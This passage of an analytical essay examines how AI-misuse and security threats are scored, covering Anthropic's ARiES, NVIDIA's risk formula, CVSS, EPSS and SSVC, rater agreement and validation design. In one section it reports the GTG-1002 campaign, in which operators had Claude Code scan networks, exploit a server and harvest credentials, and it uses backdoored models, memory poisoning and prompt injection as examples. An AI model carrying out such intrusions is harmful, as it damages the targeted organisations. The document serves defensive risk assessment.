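| Moderate on everything | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 22 |

The sum ranks all three equally. The product puts the moderate account well ahead of the two that Anthropic most wants to notice early.

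Addition also has a drawback. If Claude refused every request from a skilled and openly malicious attacker, the account could still receive most of the 35 points for Threat. An investigator may want to know about that attacker, but the points don't reflect any help from the model, as the score's name suggests they should. Guru and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their scores measure how concerning a case of misuse is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

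### Checks on the 832 accounts

The average score was 46.8. Very few accounts reached the top two tiers, High and Critical, according to *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, a blog post about Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Verizon used an earlier version of the data, in which less than 1% of 793 accounts, or at most seven, were in those tiers.

Guru and colleagues tested whether technical sophistication drives the ranking by removing it from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between scores with and without it was 0.96 across all 832 accounts. This supports their claim that the highest scores don't depend on the sophistication rating. But it is weak evidence of whether the rating is any good, because removing a small part of a total always leaves something that correlates strongly with the total. If the sophistication ratings were random numbers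 with a third of the spread of the rest of the score, removing them would still leave an ordinary correlation of about 0.95.

Removing a rating is the same as setting its weight to zero. The same data could be used to test doubling Impact's weight or multiplying the three components, but Guru and colleagues report neither test.

They also found that sophistication correlates at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and that the number of techniques an actor used correlates at 0.27 with the score. They conclude that skill and breadth, which analysts have traditionally used to judge attackers, are weak guides to how much an actor gains from AI. Two things weaken that conclusion. The score includes points for intent and evasion, so it doesn't isolate what the actor gained. The sample also contains only banned accounts. If Anthropic bans an account when either its skill or its requests look alarming,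 the unskilled accounts in the sample will tend to have alarming requests, which lowers the correlation.

The share of accounts rated Medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic says the data are consistent with AI making attackers more of a threat. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. Better models could also have contributed. The Vulnerability component rates what the model can do, so the same request could score higher with a more capable version of Claude. The underlying change may also be smaller than it looks from the percentages. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would explain the whole increase.

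### Is the finding about lateral movement circular?

Lateral movement means moving from one machine to others inside a network an attacker has already entered. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, nearly ten more than the overall average. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor.

Whether this is a discovery depends on how techniques enter the score. The report describes lateral movement, credential dumping (stealing stored passwords) and web shells (hidden remote controls on a web server) as techniques that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that accounts get extra points for using these techniques, the finding only repeats the weights. But the "weight" of a technique may instead be the average score of the accounts that used it. This second reading is plausible because the three published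 components don't mention technique weights.

Even on the second reading, the finding is partly circular, because investigators judge impact from the same activity that supplies the list of techniques. Someone moving through a network usually has a victim, so evidence of lateral movement is also evidence of impact, which is worth up to 30 points. A fairer test would compare the 54 accounts with the others on Threat alone. Guru and colleagues removed sophistication from the total "to avoid circularity", but they describe no equivalent check for techniques.

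The finding can't explain much of the year's increase either. If both halves of the year had the same number of accounts, the 22.6-percentage-point rise would represent about 94 accounts, but only 54 used lateral movement all year.

The result for interfaces is harder to dismiss as circular. The score gives extra points for coding agents and programmatic access, yet accounts that used only chat, only programmatic access or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. The interface may be worth few points, or chat users may have scored higher on other factors. The comparison may also have been too weak to find a difference, since 80% of the actors used Claude Code and the remaining groups were small.

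### GTG-1002, the account that scored 100

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the actor behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The operators ran Claude Code on a machine set up for penetration testing and connected attack tools to it, so the AI could run commands as well as suggest them. The AI scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and access tokens, and used them to reach more systems. People set the strategy and directed the final download of data.

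GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, while the median actor used 16. But several Low-risk actors used more than 30, so counting techniques would not have singled out this campaign. Guru and colleagues say the campaign differed in its orchestration, meaning that an AI agent linked the stages of the attack and decided what to try next.

ARiES has no component for orchestration, although several existing ratings could register part of it:

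- The interface rating rewards coding agents, but most of the other accounts used one too.
- The sophistication rating covers custom tooling, so it could reflect the operators' setup. But the top six accounts keep their order without it.
- The rating of the model's contribution is the best candidate, since a model that carries out an attack contributes more than one that drafts a script.
- The impact rating registers the damage, whether an agent or a team of people caused it.

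The total can't show which of these mattered. An account scores 100 only if it gets the maximum on all three components. A skilled human team that used Claude for advice might also score 100 if it did enough damage.

We also can't tell from GTG-1002 whether Anthropic was right to add, because an account with the maximum score on every component ranks first whether the scores are added or multiplied. The choice of formula matters for accounts further down the list that score high on some components and low on others.

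Anthropic could rate orchestration directly, for example by counting how many commands the agent runs between human instructions. But if the score is a sum, this would add as many points for someone who automates scans of a practice network as for someone breaking into a ministry. Guru and colleagues want to add categories for such behaviour to ATT&CK and are developing ways to detect it, but they don't propose a new component for the score.

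### NVIDIA's formula

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how NVIDIA assesses its AI products. A preliminary assessment gives each product a level from 1 to 5 for intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes its overall level. A more detailed assessment then scores individual hazards from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

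The first bracket represents severity, and the second represents what NVIDIA calls observability.

| Factor | Levels and values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

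No level has the value 0, so the score cannot fall to zero, which was Anthropic's concern. Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Duration resembles persistence, and detectability resembles stealth. Autonomy counts only in the preliminary assessment, and nothing rates remediation resistance.

Adding factors within a group lets a high score on one offset a low score on another. A permanent hazard that develops gradually has a severity of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and so does a transient hazard that strikes instantly. Multiplying the groups together makes a change in one matter more when the others score higher. Raising observability from 2 to 4 adds 2 points to a hazard with the lowest frequency and severity, and 32 points to one with the highest.

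The values don't suit these operations. The formula multiplies by frequency, whose values rise in equal steps, so it treats a high probability as four times a very low one. If "very low" meant one chance in 10,000 and "high" meant one in ten, the real ratio would be 1,000. The formula adds the other factors, though their values double at each step and would make more sense in a product.

Severity also leaves out how much harm the hazard does. A fault that instantly and permanently deletes a user's playlist gets the maximum severity of 4, the same as one that instantly and permanently blinds a patient. The formula resembles the standard calculation of expected harm, likelihood times loss, but omits the size of the loss. Simkin and colleagues say that exact scores provide little insight and that the relative level of risk across models and hazards is more useful, but comparing these two faults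 also requires the size of the loss.

The four invented threats show how the formula behaves. The table uses invented frequencies and speeds of onset, and gives every threat a predictability of 1:

| Threat | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory entry | 3 | 2 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 15 |
| One-off injection | 4 | 0.5 + 2 | 0.5 + 1 | 15 |
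| Backdoored model | 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 12 |
| Self-directed intrusion agent | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 8 |

The one-off injection, which was last in the plain sum, now ties for first because it happens most often. If all the threats were equally frequent, it would be last again and the backdoored model would be first. The change comes mostly from including likelihood, which the four containment factors leave out.

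### From 49 to 5

NVIDIA illustrates the method with a language model that could spread disinformation in response to malicious prompts. The hazard scores 49 before mitigation and 5 afterwards. One control blocks toxic prompts to reduce likelihood, another limits the rate of requests to slow the onset, and a third adds a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect.

The published scales can't produce a score of 49. The 324 combinations of ratings give only 36 different scores, and the only ones above 40 are 48 and 64. The example appears in a table that NVIDIA calls a template, so the numbers may be placeholders.

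If the intended score was 48, the three controls can reduce it to 5 in only a few ways. One is:

Before: 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48

After: 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5

On every possible route, the controls would have to lower frequency from the highest level to the lowest, turning a high probability of disinformation into a very low one. The example includes no test result to support such a large effect.

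Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raise the same kind of objection in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assesses the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria. They credit NVIDIA for breaking severity down and including observability, but they find it unclear how the company rates each factor, and they score it 0% on whether its risk modelling method is precisely defined. They also ask why the risk falls from exactly 49 to exactly 5, and why a remaining risk of 5 is acceptable. They recommend basing the ratings on threat scenarios that trace each step from the model to the harm.

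Stelling and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could easily set a limit on the remaining risk. With the current formula, a team could meet such a limit without preventing any harm. Suppose a disinformation hazard scores 4 × 4 × (2 + 0.5) = 40. If a watermark makes the output easy to detect, the score drops to 4 × 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 16, even if nobody checks for the watermark and just as many people believe the false stories. Krisper made this objection to the detection rating in the risk priority number, and it applies here because NVIDIA presents the result as a measure of risk.

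### A review queue or an estimate of harm

ARiES is meant to identify which AI-involved actors and techniques warrant the most attention from defenders. A sum is a sensible choice for that purpose because it keeps an account visible when one component is alarming and another is unknown. An investigator can look into the unknown component later.

A refused request shows how much the purpose matters. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark that measures the harmfulness of AI models' responses to dangerous scientific questions, uses this formula:

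score = severity of the question × refusal indicator × (executability + net new risk) / 8

The refusal indicator is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers, so a refusal makes the whole score zero. That is right for rating a response, because the person asking has learned nothing dangerous, but it would be wrong for Anthropic's review queue, where the refused request may be the clearest evidence of what the account holder wants.

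To rank expected harm, a company does have to multiply, but it should multiply probabilities by losses instead of multiplying ratings. Suppose the accidental exploit in Anthropic's first scenario has a 1% chance of spreading and would cost $10 million if it did. The expected loss is $100,000. Because an unknown probability isn't the same as zero, the unclear intent doesn't reduce the product to zero.

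However, the estimate is only as accurate as that 1%. If the true chance could be from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss could be from $10,000 to $1 million. In ARiES, the same doubt about intent can change the total by at most the 35 points available for Threat. This makes the ranking more stable, but it also means an account with 60 points won't necessarily do more damage than one with 40.

NVIDIA needs an estimate of harm more, because it wants engineers to compare ways of reducing risk. For the disinformation hazard, they could estimate how many false stories get through each month, how many people see each one before someone removes it, and what share of those people believe it. Multiplying the three would give the number of people misled each month. A filter that stopped half the stories would halve that number, but in the current formula the frequency might stay at "high" and the score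 wouldn't change.

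## Do assessors agree, and do the scores predict harm?

A threat score is reliable if different assessors, or the same assessor on different days, give the same threat the same score. It is valid if it rises with whatever it is meant to track, such as the damage a threat does or the time a team needs to contain it.

A reliable score can still be invalid. Assessors using a persistence rubric based on an agent's memory could all give the backdoored model the lowest rating, yet be wrong about how long the backdoor lasts. Poor reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two assessors' scores. If those scores correlate at 0.49, the correlation between one assessor's score and harm can be at most 0.7.

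### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of identical ratings, but this share is high whenever one answer is very common. Suppose two assessors sort 20 threats by stealth:

| | Assessor B: hard to detect | Assessor B: easy to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: hard to detect | 2 | 2 |
| Assessor A: easy to detect | 2 | 14 |

They agree on 16 threats, or 80%. But each calls 80% of the threats easy to detect, so two people guessing at those rates would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which uses it to compare human and automated graders of coding agents, gives the formula:

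kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected from guessing.

On an ordinal scale, an analyst also has to decide how much worse a two-step disagreement is than a one-step one. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters judged seven mechanisms for governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. Kappa is 0.53 if every disagreement counts the same, 0.63 if the penalty grows with the number of steps, and 0.74 if it grows with the square of that number. The raters had chosen the squared version in advance, so they could not have picked it afterwards for its higher kappa. With so few items, agreement on one more mechanism would have raised that kappa from 0.74 to 0.87.

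Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic used in the AIVSS rater study, measures agreement among any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. According to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), an alpha above 0.667 is conventionally taken to support tentative conclusions, and one above 0.80 strong ones.

### Do people agree on CVSS ratings?

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been assessing vulnerabilities with CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each person rated four of eight vulnerabilities under version 3.1. The study focused on three metrics that experienced users had called troublesome: where the attack comes from, whether it requires a user to act, and Scope, which records whether it affects anything beyond the vulnerable component.

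| Metric | Flaw | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local |
| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network |
| Attack Vector | Interception of an app's traffic | 60% network, 30% adjacent network |
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required, 24% not |
| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% required, 42% not |
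| Scope | All five flaws tested | 60% unchanged, 40% changed |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets malicious code to run in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the code runs when the victim clicks a prepared link, whereas in the stored kind it runs when anyone opens the page. The official CVSS examples count opening the page as user interaction, but 42% of the participants didn't. With that split, two participants chosen at random would agree only 51% of the time.

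These disagreements change severity bands. A typical cross-site scripting flaw that needs no privileges and does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity gets these scores under version 3.1:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 (Medium) | 6.1 (Medium) |
| No user interaction | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.2 (High) |

Finn's coefficient, the study's agreement statistic, understates the disagreement over the interception flaw. The splits for that flaw and for Chrome are similar, but the coefficient is 0.75 for the flaw and 0.33 for Chrome because it counts "adjacent" as one step from "network" and "local" as two. The CVSS formula assigns 0.85 to network, 0.62 to adjacent and 0.55 to local, so choosing adjacent instead of network changes the input by about three quarters as much as choosing local does.

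Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two flaws they had scored before, mixed in with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity band of at least one repeated flaw. In total, 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) changed band. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, which looks more like noise than like people growing stricter.

Wunder and colleagues picked difficult cases, so the figures probably overstate disagreement on everyday flaws. Two of the four repeated items were weaknesses that do no damage on their own, and the other two had produced more disagreement in the first survey than similar flaws had. However, the study left out metrics such as privileges and damage because they depend heavily on context, and assessors could disagree about those too.

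Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the CVSS documents while rating did better, but only about a quarter did so, and 30% had never read them. 57% wrongly said the Availability metric covers the availability of data, while 38% gave the documented answer. Better guidance might therefore help more than greater experience. CVSS 4.0 replaced Scope with separate ratings of damage to other systems, so the disagreement over Scope shouldn't carry over to AIVSS, which requires version 4.0.

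Wunder and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of ratings under CVSS version 2 led to a different severity from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. Professional sources also differ from each other. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) gives the example of a flaw that scores 8.8 in the US database and 5.5 in the security company Snyk's database.

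### Language models as raters

Language models are obvious candidates for scoring because they can apply a rubric thousands of times without fatigue. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the published descriptions of more than 31,000 software flaws and asked them to rate each flaw on the eight CVSS 3.1 metrics. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

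| Metric | Baseline | Best model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 0.8 |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 8.8 |
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 89.4% | 16.8 |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 22.1 |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 25.7 |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 28.3 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 30.7 |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 40.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on Attack Vector, and GPT-5 did best on every other metric. On Attack Complexity, the other five models did worse than the baseline, although raw accuracy alone would make it look like one of the models' strongest metrics.

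GPT-5 rated the metrics correctly 79% of the time on average, but a CVSS score depends on all eight. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws. The real share is likely to be higher, because errors probably cluster in the flaws with the vaguest descriptions. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, but no model can reliably infer a fact that the description omits.

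Combining the six models raised average accuracy by only one point over GPT-5 alone, because they tended to misrate the same flaws. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all six got Availability wrong for the same 28.7% of flaws. They also report a figure of 17.9% for Attack Complexity, which can't be right because GPT-5 alone was wrong on only about 15%, but the small gain from combining models still supports the claim that their errors overlap. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a rating is correct.

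The study also treats the published ratings as correct. Where human assessors split 60 to 40, as they did on Scope, some of the models' "errors" may be defensible.

Accuracy jumped when Jafarikhah and colleagues included each flaw's public identifier, because the models could recall the published score instead of working it out. The researchers therefore left the identifiers out of the main test.

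### Agreement on AI threats

*Beyond the Mandate* reports the only study of whether raters agree on AIVSS scores. It found an alpha of 0.80, but the confidence interval extended down to 0.52, well below the threshold for even tentative conclusions. Gwet's AC2, a related statistic, was 0.98 for the same ratings. AC2 estimates chance agreement differently and gives higher values when most ratings fall in one band, so a reader who saw only one of these numbers could be misled.

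*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how well assessors agree when giving single ratings on a 0 to 3 scale. Two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls. Their ratings matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%, with a kappa of 0.58 or 0.73 depending on the weighting. They disagreed most when documents described a control but nothing showed that the system enforced it.

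The same rate of agreement would be too low to tell the leading invented threats apart, because only one point separates the backdoored model from the poisoned memory entry and the intrusion agent. If two assessors agreed on each of the four factors 60% of the time, and otherwise differed by one level in either direction at random, they would give a threat the same total 31% of the time. Their totals would be one point apart 46% of the time and at least two points apart 23% of the time.

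Language models can produce more consistent ratings of AI systems. In *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, three language-model judges reached an alpha of 0.85 across all capabilities and 0.76 on those that decide whether an agent passes a safety check. The judges must quote evidence for their ratings, but nobody has measured whether the quotations support the ratings. Assessors using CVSS have made the same errors as each other, so checking the quotations matters more than raising alpha.

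Replacing opinions with measurements doesn't always remove disagreement. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that the measured success rate of attacks on language models depends on which automated evaluator decides whether an attack worked. Attack success rate makes up 30% of the base score in the MCPThreatHive platform, so switching to an evaluator that raised the measured rate from 0.4 to 0.6 would add 0.6 points to a threat's score.

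Nobody appears to have published a study of whether assessors agree on persistence, stealth, autonomy and remediation resistance as separate properties of a threat.

### Do higher scores go with exploitation?

Most tests of validity for software flaws use exploitation as the outcome, since databases record it more often than damage. Exploited flaws are rare, so a random sample may contain hardly any. In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci therefore borrowed the case-control design that linked smoking to lung cancer. They compared exploited flaws (the cases) with similar flaws not known to be exploited (the controls) to see whether high scores were more common among the cases. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. An exploit for sale on the black market was a much better predictor of exploitation.

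Koscinski and colleagues made a newer comparison using their 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024, 13 of which were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Twelve of the 13 had a CVSS score of at least 7.0, but so did more than half of all 600 flaws. A team that fixed every flaw with a score that high would have to fix more than 300 to cover those 12, so at most 4% of its repairs would be to flaws in the catalogue, compared with 2.2% if it picked flaws at random.

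EPSS, by contrast, gave only two flaws a probability of 0.7 or more, and one of them was among the 13. Of the other 12, nine had probabilities below 0.1 and three had no EPSS score yet. The SSVC results can't count as prediction, because the assessors marked a flaw as actively exploited if it was in CISA's catalogue, and the same catalogue was used to determine the outcome.

Koscinski and colleagues found kappa values between −0.01 and 0.03 for each pair of systems, but this partly reflects how the systems use their scales. They divided the CVSS and EPSS scales into ten equal bins and counted agreement only when a flaw fell in the same bin on both. Most CVSS scores are in the upper half and most EPSS scores are near zero, so kappa would be low even if both systems ranked the flaws identically. Rank correlations, which avoid this problem, were weak to moderate between CVSS and EPSS. Only five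 flaws were in all four systems' top 100, which also suggests limited agreement.

For a larger test of EPSS, they took all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue and looked up their monthly scores before CISA listed them:

| Highest EPSS score before listing | Share of exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 19.9% |
| 0.7 or more | 15.7% |
| 0.9 or more | 8.3% |
| No score at all | 22.4% |

Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS often fails to flag exploited flaws in advance. That is true for a team that acts only when the probability reaches 0.5. But EPSS, which its developers fit to detected exploitation, is meant to give accurate probabilities, and a low probability doesn't rule out exploitation. If it gives each of 1,000 flaws a 5% chance and attackers exploit 50 of them, its probabilities are accurate even though every exploited flaw scored far below 0.5.

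A fair test would measure how often attackers exploit flaws with a score of about 5%, and whether exploited flaws score higher than the rest. A sample that contains only exploited flaws can't show either. The missing scores are a more basic problem, because EPSS can't help with a flaw that attackers use before it has a score. The data end in December 2024, so they don't test later versions of the model.

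### Do general-purpose scores tell AI attacks apart?

If every attack gets the same score, the score can't predict which one does more harm. Mansour Bahar and Wazan looked for this problem in their 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types. The CVSS Attack Vector was "network" for 55 of the 56. Under SSVC, 53 had a published proof of concept, so that factor hardly distinguished them either. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9 out of 10, and varied by less than 10% of their average within five of the seven types.

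The totals vary more than these factors suggest. The eight evasion attacks, which disguise an input so that the model misjudges it, score either 5.9 or 7.5 on CVSS. The eight poisoning and backdoor attacks range from 5.3 to 9.3. SSVC separates attacks less well, giving its most urgent label to 35 of the 40 attacks in five of the seven types.

Low variation in scores within a type isn't necessarily a fault, because attacks of the same type may be about equally harmful. Mansour Bahar and Wazan show that the scores often fail to separate attacks, but they can't show that the scores should have done so, because they had no measure of harm to compare them with.

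Their check on the language models that supplied the ratings is also weaker than it looks. They compared the models' answers with existing ratings of nine software flaws published between 2014 and 2019. The models matched every CVSS metric for seven of the nine flaws, but every SSVC value for only one. The models may have reproduced CVSS ratings from their training data, since CVSS ratings of old flaws are widely available online and SSVC ratings are not.

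Later work gives a mixed picture. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scores attacks on language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, and two of its attacks have identical ratings on all eight CVSS metrics and all twelve OWASP factors. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examines malicious "skills", which are packages that give an AI agent new abilities. It compares average CVSS 4.0 scores with five agent-specific ratings from 0 to 3:

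| Attack category | Average CVSS | Sum of the five average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 9.89 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 9.49 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 9.25 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 8.43 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 7.70 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 7.50 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 7.60 |

*SkillVetBench* presents the low CVSS scores for supply chain attacks and data exposure as a critical divergence from its own ratings. But both methods rank the seven categories in the same order, except that the last two are swapped. The new ratings therefore add very little to CVSS as a ranking of categories, though they may still separate individual skills better and set a better threshold for action.

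None of these studies compares scores with harm, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AIVSS, ARiES or NVIDIA's formula. Anthropic's internal checks on ARiES compare parts of the score with each other.

### What a validation study would need

A validation study for the four factors needs an outcome for each factor and one for the total:

| Rating | Outcome to record |
|---|---|
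| Persistence | Days until the threat ends if nobody removes it |
| Stealth | Dwell time, from the start of the threat to its detection |
| Autonomy | Number of actions the AI system takes between human checks |
| Remediation resistance | Time to eviction, from detection to confirmed removal, and the staff hours it takes |
| Total score | Dwell time plus time to eviction |

The test in the last row is whether the total score measures how hard a threat is to contain. A study of damage would also have to record losses and rate what is at stake.

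At least two assessors should rate every threat independently, without knowing the outcome and using only what a team would know on the first day. If a language model does the rating, the threats have to be new or thoroughly disguised, because its training data may include the incident report.

The people who respond to the threats shouldn't see the scores either. Otherwise they might rush to evict a threat rated 11 within a day and leave one rated 4 for a month. Threats with high scores would then look easier to remove. Counting staff hours as well as calendar time partly protects against this.

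The study also has to keep each assessor's ratings. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel that rated AI platforms on nine dimensions but stored only the averages, so nobody could calculate agreement afterwards. The paper also recommends checking for the halo effect, in which an assessor's general impression influences every rating. Measured outcomes would show whether factors with correlated ratings actually occur together.

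Leaving out undetected threats would understate the effect of stealth. When researchers plant test threats, they know which ones are still hidden and can record them as "not found after 90 days". Survival analysis can include these incomplete detection times, just as it includes patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends.

How many threats the study needs depends on how closely ratings and outcomes are related. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly these numbers:

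| True correlation | Threats needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |

Measuring agreement takes a similar effort. The AIVSS study covered 25 threats, and its interval for agreement was 0.46 wide. Halving that width would take about 100 threats, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

Planted threats can supply these numbers, but they show only how a team handles attacks its own colleagues invented. Researchers also need real incidents, and a case-control design suits these because long intrusions are rare. Several companies could pool their records, take every intrusion that lasted more than 30 days, and match each with two or three at a similar company that defenders ended within a day. Assessors would then rate all of the intrusions using only the first day's evidence.

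Finally, the score has to predict harm better than something simpler, such as a single rating. One suitable measure is the share of pairs in which the threat with the higher score also took longer to contain, counting tied scores as half. This measure uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal. Guessing would get 50% on average. Suppose the poisoned memory entry took 6 hours to contain, the one-off injection 1, the backdoored model 40 and the intrusion agent 60. The plain sum orders four of the six pairs correctly, ties on one and gets one wrong, for 75%. Remediation resistance alone also gets 75%, so on these invented figures, adding the other three ratings would not have improved the result.

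## When is a decision table better than a formula?

A decision table lists the possible combinations of ratings and assigns an outcome to each. A decision tree holds the same information, but the assessor answers one question at a time and follows the branches to an outcome. Neither adds or multiplies ratings, so changing the labels from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 1, 4, 5 doesn't change the result.

### Interactions that no sum can express

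Suppose a team considers a threat urgent if it is both autonomous and stealthy, because it can do a lot of damage unseen, or if it is both persistent and hard to remove, because it will stay. Other pairs of high ratings don't worry the team. Four test cases show what this rule requires:

| Case | Persistence | Stealth | Autonomy | Remediation resistance | Urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
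| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | No |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |

On every factor, one of A and B is rated 3 and the other 0, and the same is true of C and D. A and B therefore have the same combined total as C and D, whatever the labels and scoring weights. This means an additive score cannot put both A and B above a cut-off and both C and D below it. A decision table can, because it lists the outcome for each of the four separately.

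A decision table needs a cell for every combination of levels, so it grows quickly as factors are added. Four factors with four levels each make 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and ten factors with three levels each, as in AIVSS, make 3¹⁰ = 59,049. At a minute per cell, the first table would take about four hours to fill in and the second nearly 1,000. Dominance saves some of this work. If the team puts a threat with four 2s in the top tier, the other 15 combinations of 2s and 3s belong there too. Merging levels saves more, and CVSS 4.0 does something similar when it sorts millions of vectors into 270 groups.

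### A table for the four invented threats

The urgency rule fits in four cells if the team counts a rating of 2 or 3 as high:

| | Persistence and remediation resistance both high | Not both high |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy and stealth both high** | Now | This week |
| **Not both high** | This week | Routine |

The next table compares the results with the plain sum, and shows what happens if only a 3 counts as high:

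| Threat | Plain sum | Outcome if 2 or 3 is high | Outcome if only 3 is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 9 | This week | This week |
| Poisoned memory entry | 8 | This week | Routine |
| Self-directed intrusion agent | 8 | Now | Routine |
| One-off injection | 5 | Routine | Routine |

With the lower cut-off, the intrusion agent overtakes the backdoored model, and the one-off injection stays last. With the higher cut-off, the intrusion agent drops from first to joint last. The team no longer has to decide how far apart the levels are, but it must decide where "high" begins.

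That decision is easier to discuss than a distance between levels. In the rubric for remediation resistance, for example, level 2 begins when the team has to search for affected items or rebuild something, and people can debate whether that is the right threshold. But a small rating error at the threshold has a larger effect than it would in a sum. If an assessor lowers the poisoned memory entry's remediation resistance from 2 to 1, its sum falls by only one point, but its outcome falls from This week to Routine.

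### Why the car industry dropped the risk priority number

In 2019, two car industry bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, published a joint handbook on failure mode and effects analysis. It replaced the risk priority number with a table called Action Priority. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they now look up the combination in the table to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. For High, the team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. For Medium it should do so, and for Low it may.

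The reason given in the handbook is that the product gives the three ratings equal influence, while the table puts severity first, then occurrence, then detection. A fault rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection has a product of 80 and a High Action Priority, while a fault rated 3, 7 and 10 in the same order has a product of 210 and a Low Action Priority.

The table groups neighbouring ratings, so it needs at most 100 cells instead of 1,000. It doesn't always separate faults with the same product, though. Wheeler's vehicle hazard and his flaw in fit and finish both have a product of 360, and the table rates both High because both are so common.

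### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization applies the same idea to software flaws. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues proposed it in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019) to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. They called their decision trees an "informed hypothesis" and invited others to test them.

Different organisations use different trees. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* describes one for organisations that install patches, which asks about exploitation and how exposed the system is, among other things. CISA has its own tree for US government bodies and critical infrastructure. It asks four questions:

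| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence, public proof of concept, active exploitation |
| Can attackers automate the first four steps of an attack? | No, yes |
| How much control or information does the attacker gain? | Partial, total |
| How badly would it affect the organisation's mission and the public? | Low, medium, high |

These make 36 combinations, each leading to one of four outcomes. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. Act means involving senior leaders too and fixing it as soon as possible.

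Suppose attackers are already exploiting a flaw. They can't automate the attack, but it gives them total control, and the effect on the mission and the public is medium. The outcome is Attend. If they could automate the attack, it would be Act.

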